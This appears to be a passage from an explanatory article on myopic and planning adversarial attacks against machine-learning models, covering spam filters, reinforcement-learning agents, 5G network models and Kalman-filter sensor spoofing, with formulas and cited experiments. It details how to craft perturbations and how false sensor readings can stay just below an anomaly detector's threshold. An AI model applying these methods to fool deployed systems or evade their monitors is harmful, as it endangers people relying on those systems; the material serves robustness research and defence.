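# Myopic adversarial attacks on machine-learning models and when they are a realistic threat

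## What makes an attack on a machine-learning model myopic?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the data that a machine-learning model receives, meant to make the model, or the system around it, go wrong. For example, a spammer might add innocent words to an email until the filter lets it through. Researchers call some of these attacks myopic, or short-sighted, in two senses. Usually they mean that the attacker picks whatever change does the most harm now, without planning for what follows. *Wild Networks* (Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues, 2022), a study of 5G mobile networks, uses the word more literally, for an attacker who controls only their own device, never sees what the model does with the data, and has to guess. Because these two kinds of attacker have little in common, evidence about how dangerous one is does not carry over to the other.

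### Models, perturbations and stages

A model, for present purposes, is a function. It takes a list of measured quantities, the features, and returns an output. An email filter might take word counts and return "spam" or "legitimate"; a model like this, which assigns each input to one of several classes, is a classifier. Let $x$ be the raw thing (the email), $F_x$ its features and $M(F_x)$ the model's output. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack as the search for a small change $\delta$, the perturbation, that meets one of two conditions:

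$$M(F_x + \delta) \neq M(F_x) \qquad \text{or} \qquad M(F_{x+\delta}) \neq M(F_x)$$

An attacker can either edit the features directly or change the original object, such as an email, from which the system then computes the features. In both cases the correct answer stays the same, so a spam email is still spam. Changing the object gives the attacker less control, because one change can move several features at once. For example, someone who pads a network connection with junk bytes may also unintentionally alter its recorded duration.

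Most researchers cap the size of the perturbation $\delta$ at an attack budget, often written $\epsilon$, so that $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$. The cap can represent a physical limit, such as the energy an attacker can spend, or the need to stay unnoticed. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt that real attackers keep to any such limit. They think an attacker weighs cost against benefit and will use a large, obvious change if it costs little.

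An attack can come during training or inference. At the training stage, when the model learns or updates itself, an attacker can poison it by tampering with the data it learns from. At the inference stage, when the trained model is in use, an attacker can alter an input without changing the model. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this the deployment stage and the altering of inputs "evasion". Both kinds of attack are older than the current wave of deep learning. *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), traces the field to work on spam filters in 2004, which showed that a few well-chosen edits could fool a simple classifier and leave the message readable.

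### What the attacker knows

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. The goal might be to get one email past a filter, or to make the filter useless for everybody. Knowledge covers the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. Capability covers which data the attacker can manipulate and under what constraints. Malware, for example, must still work after the attacker has disguised it. In Biggio and Roli's framework, the strategy follows from the other three parts by solving an optimisation problem to find the change that best serves the goal, given what the attacker knows and can do.

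Researchers mostly sort attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model fully and can compute which perturbation works best. Few real attackers know this much, and NIST says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test models against the worst case. A black-box attacker can only send the model inputs and read the outputs. This access can be enough, since according to NIST recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. Biggio and Roli add that even black-box attackers know something about their target. Someone attacking a malware detector, for example, knows that it detects malware and must have some idea which changes to a program would affect the detector's input.

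Grey-box attackers fall between white-box and black-box attackers; they might know the model's architecture, for example, but not its parameters. A no-box attacker cannot query the model but has its training data and, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, its feature set, which is enough to train a copy and test attacks on it. All four kinds of attacker can therefore optimise their attacks, on either the real model or a stand-in.

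### Short-sighted in time

Short-sightedness in time needs a "next step" to ignore, which is why most of the work on it concerns reinforcement learning. The victim there is an agent: a program that observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action by a rule (its policy, $\pi$), collects a reward, and finds itself in a new state. The agent aims for a high total, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

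$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

An attacker can make an agent choose badly by falsifying what it observes, for example by altering a camera image. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, call such an attacker myopic if the perturbation depends on the current observation and the agent's policy but not on future states and actions. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, describe a myopic attack as one that "does not plan for the future".

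Write $L(s_t, \delta_t)$ for the harm that a perturbation does at step $t$. A one-step attacker solves a fresh problem at every step:

$$\delta_t^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(s_t, \delta)$$

A planning attacker chooses all the perturbations together:

$$(\delta_0^{*}, \dots, \delta_T^{*}) = \arg\max_{\|\delta_t\| \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} L(s_t, \delta_t)\Big], \quad \text{where } s_{t+1} \text{ depends on } s_t \text{ and } \delta_t$$

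A myopic attacker ignores the later losses that its current move can lead to. Suppose an attacker can make a delivery robot lose 3 points by stalling it, or 1 point by nudging it into a side street where it will lose another 10. A myopic attacker stalls the robot because that does more immediate damage, while a planning attacker chooses the side street for a total loss of 11. Sun and colleagues give a similar example, in which a myopic attacker only keeps the agent from its best action and a stronger one leads it into a trap. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) defines the planning attacker's objective as choosing the strategy that minimises the agent's expected reward over an entire run. It also includes a variant in which the attacker maximises its own reward, for example for crashing a vehicle.

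Real attacks fit the two formulas a little less neatly. Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wrote a myopic and a look-ahead attack side by side. Their attacker tampers with the agent's actions (think of the commands to a motor) instead of its observations. Write $r_k(a)$ for the reward that the agent collects by taking action $a$ at step $k$, and $b$ for the attack budget. At each step $t$ the myopic version solves

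$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le b} \; \Big[\, r_t(a_t + \delta) \;+\; r_{t+1}(a_{t+1}) + \dots + r_T(a_T) \,\Big]$$

while the look-ahead version picks a sequence of perturbations for the next $H$ steps under one shared budget. Oddly, the myopic formula contains future rewards too. The later actions in it, from $a_{t+1}$ on, carry no perturbation, however: the attacker computes as if the agent will carry on undisturbed after this one blow. And because the attacker has no direct access to the reward, the algorithm may use the agent's own learned estimate of how much long-run reward each action brings. A "myopic" attack can therefore rest on a measure of harm that already looks ahead. It lacks any plan for the attacker's own next moves, and any way to save up budget for them.

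"One step" can also be mistaken for one step of calculation. NIST describes the fast gradient sign method, a well-known way of computing a perturbation, as a single iteration of an optimiser, and projected gradient descent as many iterations. Belaire and colleagues still count projected gradient descent as myopic because, however many iterations the attacker runs, the result is one perturbation for one moment.

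If planning does more harm, why would anyone study attackers who don't plan? Mostly because planning is expensive. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) shows that finding the worst attacker against a fixed policy amounts to solving a second reinforcement-learning problem, with the attacker as the agent. Sun and colleagues point out that this second problem can be as large as the space of everything the victim might observe, which becomes unmanageable when the observations are images. Hallyburton, Khazraei and Pajic (2022), in *Optimal Myopic Attacks on Nonlinear Estimation*, meet a different obstacle in control engineering. Their attacker feeds false sensor readings to a system that estimates its own state, such as a drone's position, and at each step $k$ chooses the falsification $a_k$ that maximises

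$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\| C\,(x_k - \hat{x}_k(a_k)) \big\|^2$$

Here $x_k$ is the true state, $\hat{x}_k$ is the system's estimate of it, and $C$ is a weighting that picks out the errors the attacker cares about. They acknowledge that a general attacker could accept a short-term loss for a long-term gain. But the estimation error can grow without limit, and they found a long-horizon version hard to formalise and to compute in real time. The one-step version has an exact solution that is quick to compute.

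### The immediate effect on a classifier

An attacker who optimises only the immediate effect on a classifier is short-sighted in time. The attacker in Apruzzese and colleagues' work could not optimise that effect because they could not observe it.

Calling an attack "myopic" adds nothing, though, when the target is a fixed classifier that handles unrelated inputs. If changing today's email doesn't affect tomorrow's, and each email has its own budget, then each term in the planning objective can be maximised separately, so the one-step attack is already the best plan available. Attacks on agents began as direct transfers from this setting. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) describes an early method, which perturbs every image an agent sees, as a direct extension of attacks on classifiers because it computes each perturbation independently of the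 rest. When each decision affects what comes next, an attack that treats inputs separately can miss a better plan.

An attacker has future rounds to consider when a classifier's owner keeps retraining it. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner who repeatedly sets a rule (a classifier, a price, a pattern of security patrols) and someone who responds to it. A myopic responder always maximises its payoff against the current rule, whereas a non-myopic one may accept a lower payoff today in order to mislead the learner and do better later. The responder maximises $\sum_t \gamma^t v_t$, where $v_t$ is the payoff in round $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ discounts later payoffs.

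This makes short-sightedness a matter of degree, and partly of circumstance. Suppose the learner waits $D$ rounds before acting on anything it observes. A deception today can then pay off only from round $D$ onwards, and everything from there on is worth at most

$$\gamma^{D} + \gamma^{D+1} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^{D}}{1-\gamma}$$

so a rational responder will never sacrifice more than that in the present. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a delay of 50 rounds the figure is about 0.05. A patient attacker facing a slow learner behaves almost like a myopic one.

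"Immediate" also has a looser meaning in poisoning attacks, because a poisoned example does not affect the model until the model trains on it. The greedy attacker in *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) considers only the immediate reward, but must still account for the next training step.

### Seeing only one's own device

The myopic attacker in *Wild Networks* is an ordinary customer with a phone or other device on a 5G network. The operator uses machine-learning models inside the network, for example to decide which connections deserve priority. The customer can change how the device behaves, and knows or infers a few of the features that a model uses. They cannot see the model's output or the other inputs that the network combines with that output. The device receives only the network's response to all users at once, which Apruzzese and colleagues consider too complex to learn from. They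 describe the attacker's "sight" as ending at the device. Among the attacker types they compare, this is the only one who cannot optimise a perturbation at all. Even the no-box attacker, who also cannot see the model's predictions, can test perturbations on a copy of the model.

Attackers who are myopic in time, by contrast, are usually assumed to know a great deal about the victim. Hallyburton and colleagues give theirs "near-complete knowledge", which covers the control signals, the measurement model, live sensor data and everything else on their list except the system's intended destination. Lee and colleagues assume access to the agent's actions, its trained network and its training environment. The attacker needs this knowledge because finding the change that does most harm right now requires knowing, or at least estimating, how the victim will respond to each candidate. Even near-complete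 knowledge is not quite enough for the ideal attack of Hallyburton and colleagues, which requires the true state of the system. No one has that, so they substitute the attacker's own estimate and prove a bound on the difference.

Planning ahead is separate from observing much of the target system, and an attacker can do either without the other. *How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing* (Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker that plans ahead with a limited view. A base station uses reinforcement learning to allocate blocks of radio capacity, and a jammer with limited energy tries to make as many requests fail as possible. The jammer cannot access or query the station's model. It senses which blocks are free, listens for the short messages that devices send when a transmission fails, and trains its own model on what it hears.

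| | Sees or knows the model | Limited sight |
|---|---|---|
| **One step** | False sensor readings chosen one step at a time (Hallyburton and colleagues) | 5G customer guessing from their own device (Apruzzese and colleagues) |
| **Many steps** | Look-ahead attack on an agent's actions (Lee and colleagues) | Jammer that learns from overheard failure messages (Shi and colleagues) |

The examples in the right-hand column fit less well. The 5G customer is in the top row only by default, because the threat model gives them no horizon and they only guess. The jammer sees much more than the customer, since it learns from a failure message whether an attack worked, and the customer gets no such feedback. Attackers also vary in how much they can see by degrees that two columns cannot show, with black-box attackers somewhere in the middle.

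### How the word came into use

Game theorists studied myopic players well before machine-learning security researchers took up the idea; Haghtalab and colleagues cite studies of learning from such players from as early as 2003. Lee and colleagues appear to have been the first to use the word for attacks on learned agents, in September 2019, though such attacks were already a few years old. According to *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the early attacks, from 2017, aimed for large damage at the current moment, later ones added rough estimates of future value, and others then computed optimal attacks by treating the attacker's task as its own decision problem.

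Shi and colleagues brought the word "myopic" to mobile networks in January 2021, still in the sense of time. Their "myopic" jammer maximises the instantaneous impact and serves as a baseline for the jammer that learns. Sun and colleagues used the word in the same sense that year, in quotation marks. In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues, also writing about mobile networks, introduced the sense of limited sight, so readers of 5G papers have to check which kind of "myopic attack" is meant.

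The term "myopic" has since become a routine category in reinforcement learning. Belaire and colleagues label whole sets of results "versus myopic adversaries" and say that researchers tested robust agents only against these adversaries until about 2023. That date looks somewhat late, because Sun and colleagues were already training agents against a planning attacker in 2021.

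## How is a one-step attack on a deployed model set up?

An attacker can find the most harmful change within the budget with a one-line calculation when the target is a single prediction by a linear model. When the target is an agent that acts repeatedly, much of the difficulty is in choosing how to measure harm.

### A single prediction

A spam filter might multiply an email's two features by the weights $w = (1, -2)$, add the results, and flag the email when the score is above zero. An email with features $x = (3, 1)$ scores $3 - 2 = 1$, so the filter catches it. If the spammer can change each feature by at most 0.4, they lower the first to 2.6, because its weight is positive, and raise the second to 1.4, because its weight is negative. The score becomes $2.6 - 2.8 = -0.2$, and the email gets through.

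No other change within the budget lowers the score further. In general the best perturbation and its effect are

$$\delta = -\epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(w), \qquad w^{\top}\delta = -\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

which here gives a drop of $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$. Because the drop is a sum over features, a model with thousands of inputs can be badly wrong after a change too small to notice in any one of them.

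Neural networks are not linear, but an attacker can treat one as linear close to the current input. The fast gradient sign method does this. It replaces the weights with the gradient of the loss $J$, the quantity that training tries to make small, and moves every feature by $\epsilon$ in the direction that makes the loss larger:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Huang, Papernot and colleagues write in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) that the shortcut works because deep networks often learn functions made of surprisingly large linear pieces.

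The spammer loses nothing by ignoring the future if each email has its own budget and the filter treats each one separately. Ignoring the future can hurt the spammer when the emails are linked, for example by a single budget for a thousand emails or a filter that blocks a sender after three suspicious messages. An agent's steps are always linked, so the same problem arises there.

### Three ways to mislead an agent

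*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) describes the usual attack on a trained agent. At each step, the attacker sees the true state $s_t$ and shows the agent a false one, $\tilde{s}_t$. The agent chooses its action based on the false state, but the next state depends on the true state and that action. For example, falsifying a car's position reading doesn't move the car, and causes harm only if it changes how the car steers.

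The attack can therefore do damage only by changing the agent's choice of action. Sun and colleagues point out that showing the agent $\tilde{s}$ instead of $s$ amounts to replacing its policy $\pi(\cdot|s)$ with $\pi(\cdot|\tilde{s})$. The standard one-step attacks differ in how they score that replacement. Suppose a car can brake, swerve or accelerate, and these actions are worth 10, 9 and 0 points in the long run. Without an attack, the car brakes.

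Huang and colleagues treat the agent's favourite action $a^*$ like a classifier's correct label and make it less likely:

$$\max_{\tilde{s}} \; -\log \pi(a^*|\tilde{s})$$

This assumes that the agent is good at its task, so that the action it ranks highest is the best one. It also needs a workaround for deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the value of every action and always take the highest-valued one. Such a policy switches abruptly between actions, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker turns the value estimates into smooth probabilities and uses these only to compute the perturbation.

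Huang and colleagues tested the method on four Atari games and three training algorithms. In many cases a budget of 0.001, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, cut the agent's score by half or more. An ordinary 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so a change of 0.001 disappears when the image is saved. An attacker would have to change the numbers inside the agent's software, after the image has been converted. Agents are also vulnerable to changes large enough for an image to store. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the attacker one full brightness step and ten rounds of gradient calculation instead of one. A DQN agent that had won every point in Pong (a score of 21) lost every point (−21), and the score in Freeway fell from 34 to 0.

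The best attack also depends on how the budget is measured. In the two-feature example, the spammer could move each feature by 0.4, or 0.8 in total. If only the total is limited, the spammer should put all 0.8 into the second feature, which has the larger weight. The score then falls to $3 - 2 \times 1.8 = -0.6$ instead of −0.2. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in Atari games, where changing a few pixels a lot did the most damage for a given $\epsilon$. Their agents receive the last four frames at 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, so even $\epsilon = 0.001$ per number gives a total large enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. In one Pong example, the best perturbation of this kind drew a fake ball below the real one, which a human viewer might notice.

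An attacker without access to the agent's network can train a substitute in the same game and use it to compute perturbations. Huang and colleagues found that these attacks were weaker when the attacker also did not know the agent's training algorithm and trained the substitute with a different one, but they still lowered the agent's score significantly in most games.

In the car example, making braking less likely may only make the car swerve, at a cost of one point. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, objected to the earlier method on these grounds. A classifier's wrong answers usually count as equally wrong, they note, but an agent has a worst action. They define it as the action $a_w$ with the lowest value in the agent's own estimates, and aim for it directly:

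$$\max_{\tilde{s}} \; \log \pi(a_w|\tilde{s})$$

Their attacker computes the gradient of this objective and tries several step sizes along it. For each candidate, the attacker determines which action the agent would take and looks up that action's value in the true state. It then sends the candidate with the lowest value. Unlike Huang and colleagues' attacker, it checks the expected result before sending anything.

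Pattanaik and colleagues compared the attacks on two small control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. Their method did more damage than Huang and colleagues' version, and so did a much cruder one that tries random noise several times and keeps the sample that leads to the lowest-valued action. Random noise uses no gradient, which suggests that much of the gain came from checking candidates against the value estimates. Random search is feasible here because the agent observes only a few numbers. It would probably do far worse with 28,224 pixel values.

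Zhang and colleagues proposed a third objective, the maximal action difference attack, which needs no value estimates. The attacker makes the agent's behaviour as different as possible from what it would have been:

$$\max_{\tilde{s}} \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\tilde{s})\big)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Many robot controllers choose an action by adding a fixed amount of random noise to a mean action $\mu(s)$. For them the objective reduces to

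$$\max_{\tilde{s}} \; \big(\mu(s) - \mu(\tilde{s})\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(s) - \mu(\tilde{s})\big)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise. A shift in the action counts for more if the agent is usually precise about it. At the true observation the difference is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient there is zero too and gives the attacker no direction. Adding random noise to the search gets it moving.

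The case for this objective rests on a theorem. If the largest change that any allowed perturbation can make to the action probabilities is $D$ (the total variation distance), then even the strongest attacker cannot reduce the agent's value by more than $\alpha D$, with

$$\alpha = 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big] \max |R|$$

Small changes in behaviour therefore guarantee small losses, though a large change can be harmless. The guarantee is also very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times the largest reward for a single step, while the agent can never lose more than 200 times that reward, so the bound is informative only when $D$ is below roughly 0.01, or one percentage point of probability. The theorem gives a sensible reason to train agents that react smoothly, but only weak grounds for expecting the largest change in behaviour to be the most harmful.

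### How much of the future the attacker counts

An action's value, usually written $Q(s,a)$, is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and follows its policy afterwards. An attacker who steers the agent to the action with the lowest $Q$ therefore counts the future, but only as it would be without further attacks. Written out in full, they solve

$$\min_{\tilde{s}} \sum_a \pi(a|\tilde{s})\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

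where $s'$ is the next state and $V(s')$ is what that state is worth to an agent that nobody disturbs. Zhang and colleagues show that the strongest possible attacker solves almost the same problem, with $V(s')$ replaced by $\tilde{V}(s')$, the value of the next state if the attack continues. Consider a robot that can take a safe detour or a narrow bridge. Undisturbed, it crosses the bridge without trouble, so $V$ is high there and the one-step attacker sees no reason to send it that way. A planning attacker, who knows that one more false reading on the bridge will tip the robot over, does.

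The accuracy of the value estimates limits how well this kind of attack works. For robots with continuous actions, the attacker adjusts the false observation in small steps to lower $Q$. Zhang and colleagues found a mistake in how Pattanaik and colleagues did this. The earlier version computed the value of the action as if the false observation were true. But falsifying a speedometer doesn't change the car's speed, so the attacker needs to estimate how bad the resulting action is at the real speed. The corrected attack, which keeps the true state fixed in $Q$, was more successful.

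Other problems are harder to fix. The value estimates are a by-product of training that the finished agent doesn't need in order to act, and they may be poor. Some popular training methods, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), estimate only the value of states, not individual actions. Korkmaz, in *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function for Non-Optimal Actions*, reports that agents trained to withstand attacks are less accurate than ordinary agents at estimating the value of non-optimal actions, which are the actions this attacker has to rank. If an attack based on value estimates fails against such an agent, the agent may be robust, or bad estimates may have misled the attacker.

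Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by having the attacker learn separate value estimates from observing the trained agent. They call this the robust Sarsa attack, after a standard learning algorithm. A penalty during learning keeps the estimates from changing sharply when an action changes slightly, since such sharp changes would mislead the attacker. They tested the attack on PPO agents controlling three simulated walking robots. The table gives average rewards over 50 runs, and lower rewards mean a more damaging attack.

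| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Victim's value estimates | Largest change in action | Attacker's own value estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

The attack that changed the action as much as possible removed 78% of Humanoid's reward but only 3% of Walker2d's. An evaluator who tried only that attack would have thought Walker2d nearly immune, but another attack with the same budget removed 80% of its reward. The victim's own estimates look especially poor in this comparison, partly because PPO estimates only the value of states, which is the wrong quantity for this purpose. The slightly higher Humanoid scores under two of the attacks are well within the variation between runs. Since every attack in the table is a one-step attack, the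 choice of harm measure alone can determine whether an attack has no visible effect or removes most of the reward.

All of these results come from games and simulators, where the attacker has unlimited time to compute each perturbation. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, argue that existing attacks are feasible in principle but hard to carry out in practice, because some are too slow to fool an agent in real time and others need to modify past observations. In the Atari set-up, for example, if an agent's input contains the last four frames, an attacker who perturbs the whole input also changes three frames that the agent has already received.

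### Falsifying sensor readings in a control system

Hallyburton and colleagues, who chose a one-step goal partly for the sake of speed, attack an extended Kalman filter, a widely used method for tracking something like an aircraft's position from noisy sensors. At each step the filter predicts the state from the laws of motion and compares the sensor reading with what the prediction implies. It then moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading. If $\hat{x}^-$ is the prediction, $\tilde{y}$ the gap between the actual and the expected reading, and $K$ a weight called the gain, the new estimate is

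$$\hat{x} = \hat{x}^- + K\tilde{y}$$

An anomaly detector protects the filter by discarding any reading for which $g = \tilde{y}^{\top} S^{-1} \tilde{y}$, the squared gap relative to its expected spread $S$, exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Engineers might set $\tau$ so that 99% of untampered readings pass. When the detector discards a reading, the filter keeps its prediction.

Hallyburton and colleagues' first objective is maximum deviation, which means making the error in the estimate as large as possible at this step. In a one-dimensional example, the filter predicts that a vehicle is at 100 metres, but its true position is 101 metres. The gap between measurement and prediction has an expected spread of 2 metres ($S = 4$), and the gain is 0.5. A 99% threshold is $\tau \approx 6.63$, so the detector accepts gaps of up to $\sqrt{6.63 \times 4} \approx 5.15$ metres in either direction. The attacker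 can therefore move the estimate to anywhere between 97.42 and 102.58 metres, and the best choice is 97.42, which leaves an error of 3.58 metres. A measurement outside the accepted range would trigger the detector, and the filter would fall back on its prediction of 100 metres, leaving an error of only 1 metre.

The same reasoning holds in general. A reading that the detector rejects has the same effect as one that exactly matches the prediction, so the attacker gains nothing by crossing the threshold. Within the accepted range, the squared error is a bowl-shaped function of the perturbation, so the best attack lies somewhere on the edge, where $g = \tau$. Maximizing damage therefore already keeps the attack undetected, and the attacker doesn't need to add stealth as a separate goal.

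However, the attack is stealthy only against a detector that checks each reading separately. Unaltered readings exceed a 99% threshold one time in a hundred, while this attacker's readings would be at the threshold every time. Anyone who looked at the values over a few seconds would see that something was wrong.

Hallyburton and colleagues prove that an attacker who works from an estimate of the true position chooses a perturbation that differs from the ideal one by at most $2\sqrt{\tau \lambda_{\max}(S)}$, where $\lambda_{\max}(S)$ is the largest eigenvalue of $S$. This bound offers the attacker little reassurance, because in the example it is 10.3 metres, the full width of the range that the detector accepts, and it does not shrink as the attacker's estimate improves. An attacker who wrongly believed that the vehicle was at 99 metres would push the system's estimate to 102.58, for an error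 of 1.58 metres instead of 3.58. Another of their bounds, which does depend on the quality of the attacker's estimate, limits the gap between the damage the attacker expects to do and the actual damage.

The case study simulates a radar tracking a moving target in three dimensions. The filter estimates position, velocity and acceleration, and has ten seconds to settle before an eight-second attack begins. Under the maximum-deviation attack, the filter's errors soon exceeded its uncertainty estimates, and the detector never raised an alarm. The optimiser ran faster than the simulation, so the attack was fast enough to run in real time, at least on this problem.

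A second objective, adversarial-state approach, moves the victim towards a state $\mathcal{X}$ of the attacker's choosing:

$$\min_{a} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\| C\,v(a) - \mathcal{X} \big\|^2$$

Here $a$ is the falsification, $C$ picks out the quantities the attacker cares about, and $v$ is either the filter's estimate or the true state. Moving the estimate is simpler because the attacker doesn't need to know where the vehicle really is. This attack doesn't have to reach the threshold, because a smaller falsification is enough once the target is within reach.

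Moving the vehicle itself is harder, because the attacker doesn't know how the controller will respond to a false estimate. Hallyburton and colleagues suggest pushing the estimate in the direction opposite to the intended movement. To send a drone east, the attacker would shift its estimated position west, so that the controller steers east to correct it. They write that this works well in practice but has few guarantees, and they don't test it in either of their two case studies.

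The second case study tested the simpler task. When the attacker specified only a target position, the filter's estimate reached it quickly and then overshot, because the attack ignored the estimate's velocity and the filter used that velocity in its next prediction. Specifying a target velocity as well removed the overshoot. The attacker still optimised one step at a time, but velocity carries information about the next step, much as value estimates do in attacks on agents.

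## How much more damage can an attacker do by planning ahead?

A planning attacker can always copy a one-step attacker's choices, so the best plan does at least as much damage as any one-step attack with the same budget. In tests on undefended agents, planning sometimes cut an already poor score to the lowest possible and sometimes added almost no damage. But the attacker has to find the plan, usually by trial and error. One planning method that is optimal in theory did less damage in Atari games than simple one-step attacks.

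### Two traps

Suppose an attacker can force one of three actions on an agent:

| Action | Reward now | Reward later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 5 | −100 | −95 |

Without an attack, the agent takes action A and earns 20. An attacker who considers only the immediate reward forces B, and the agent still earns 10. An attacker who plans ahead forces C, which does less immediate damage but leaves the agent with −95 in the end.

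An attacker guided by the victim's own value estimates would also choose C, since those estimates include later rewards. But the estimates don't account for further attacks, which is why this attacker saw no reason to send the robot over the narrow bridge in the earlier example. Suppose the main road is worth 20 points, the detour 10 and the bridge 18, or −100 if a second false reading tips the robot over. The value-guided attacker forces the detour, so the robot earns 10. The planner forces the bridge, which by itself lowers the robot's score by only 2 points compared with the main road, and then attacks again, bringing the score to −100. The value-guided attacker would also tip the robot over if it were on the bridge, but their first attack sends it down the detour.

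*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the way perturbations compound over a run as the main difference from attacks on classifiers.

Sun and colleagues used a trap of this kind to prove that the standard one-step attacks can miss the worst outcome. Their victim chooses actions at random with fixed probabilities, which the attacker can shift by a limited amount. For example, suppose a robot at a fork takes the bridge with probability 0.7 and otherwise takes a detour that earns 5. On the bridge it always steers straight and earns 10, though a wrong move there would lose it 100. The attacker can shift the probabilities by up to 0.2 at the fork and again on the bridge.

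On the bridge, both attackers raise the chance of a wrong move to 0.2. This cuts the bridge's value from 10 to $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 100 = -12$. At the fork they do opposite things. The one-step attacker makes the robot's preferred route less likely, so the robot takes the bridge with probability 0.5 and earns −3.5 on average. The planner makes that route more likely, so the probability is 0.9 and the average is −10.3. If $\epsilon$ is the largest possible shift at the fork, $v_b$ the value of the bridge under attack and $v_d$ the value of the detour, the two results differ by

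$$V_{\text{planner}} - V_{\text{one-step}} = 2\epsilon\,(v_b - v_d)$$

which here is $0.4 \times (-12 - 5) = -6.8$. The planner wins whenever the bridge is the better route for an undisturbed robot and the worse one for a robot under attack.

Attacks that aim for the action with the lowest estimated value fail in the same way. An attack that changes the robot's behaviour as much as possible can fail for a different reason. It counts a shift of 0.2 towards the bridge and a shift of 0.2 away from it as equally large, so it doesn't favour the harmful one. These proofs show that such traps exist, but not how often agents encounter them.

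### The attacker's own decision problem

Finding the best plan against a fixed policy is, as noted earlier, a reinforcement-learning problem with the attacker as the agent and the victim as part of the environment. The state is the true state $s$, the attacker's action is the false observation $\tilde{s}$, and the attacker's reward is the victim's loss:

$$a \sim \pi(\cdot|\tilde{s}), \qquad s' \sim P(\cdot|s,a), \qquad \text{attacker's reward} = -R(s,a)$$

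Here $\sim$ means "drawn at random from", $a$ is the victim's action, and $P$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$. The best solution to this problem is the most damaging attack that the budget allows, and any reinforcement-learning algorithm can search for it.

The most direct method, which Sun and colleagues call SA-RL, comes from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. It trains a second network that takes in the true state and outputs the false one. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the victim's network, but the attacking network has to output as many numbers as the observation contains. That might be 11 for a simple simulated robot and is 28,224 for the Atari agents described earlier.

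*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* shows when an attacker can solve such a problem efficiently. The attacker may alter the true state, the observation, the action, the reward or any combination. The paper divides each time step into four smaller ones, one for each kind of change, so the attacker needs to remember only what has happened within the current step. This keeps the size of the attacker's problem at most polynomial in that of the original. An attacker who knows the environment and the victim's policy can compute an optimal attack in polynomial time, and one who doesn't can learn it from a polynomial number of interactions. If the attacker can alter rewards, this requires that rewards take only finitely many values. A similar guarantee holds when the environment and the policy are both linear.

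The first guarantee is polynomial in the number of states, which does not help an attacker when the states are images, because four 84-by-84 frames with 256 brightness levels have $256^{28{,}224}$ possible settings. The linear guarantee does not cover deep networks. The defender's position is still worse in theory, because even a nearly optimal defence against false observations is NP-hard to compute, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

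The paper's demonstration is small enough to solve exactly. An agent has 20 moves to cross a 10-by-10 grid while avoiding lava, and scores 3 if nobody interferes. The attacker can act only in two corner regions. The best attack cut the score to −100 when the attacker could falsify the agent's observations, to −160 when it could change the agent's actions, and to 0 when it could move the agent itself. The damage therefore depended on what the attacker could alter. The scores don't measure how much planning adds, because the paper didn't run a one-step attack for comparison.

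Timing becomes part of the plan when an attacker can't afford to strike at every step. Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train an attacker that chooses only whether to perturb or wait, and leave the perturbation itself to a standard one-step method. The attacker's reward is

$$r = \alpha\,(r_s - r_a) + (1-\alpha)\,r_l$$

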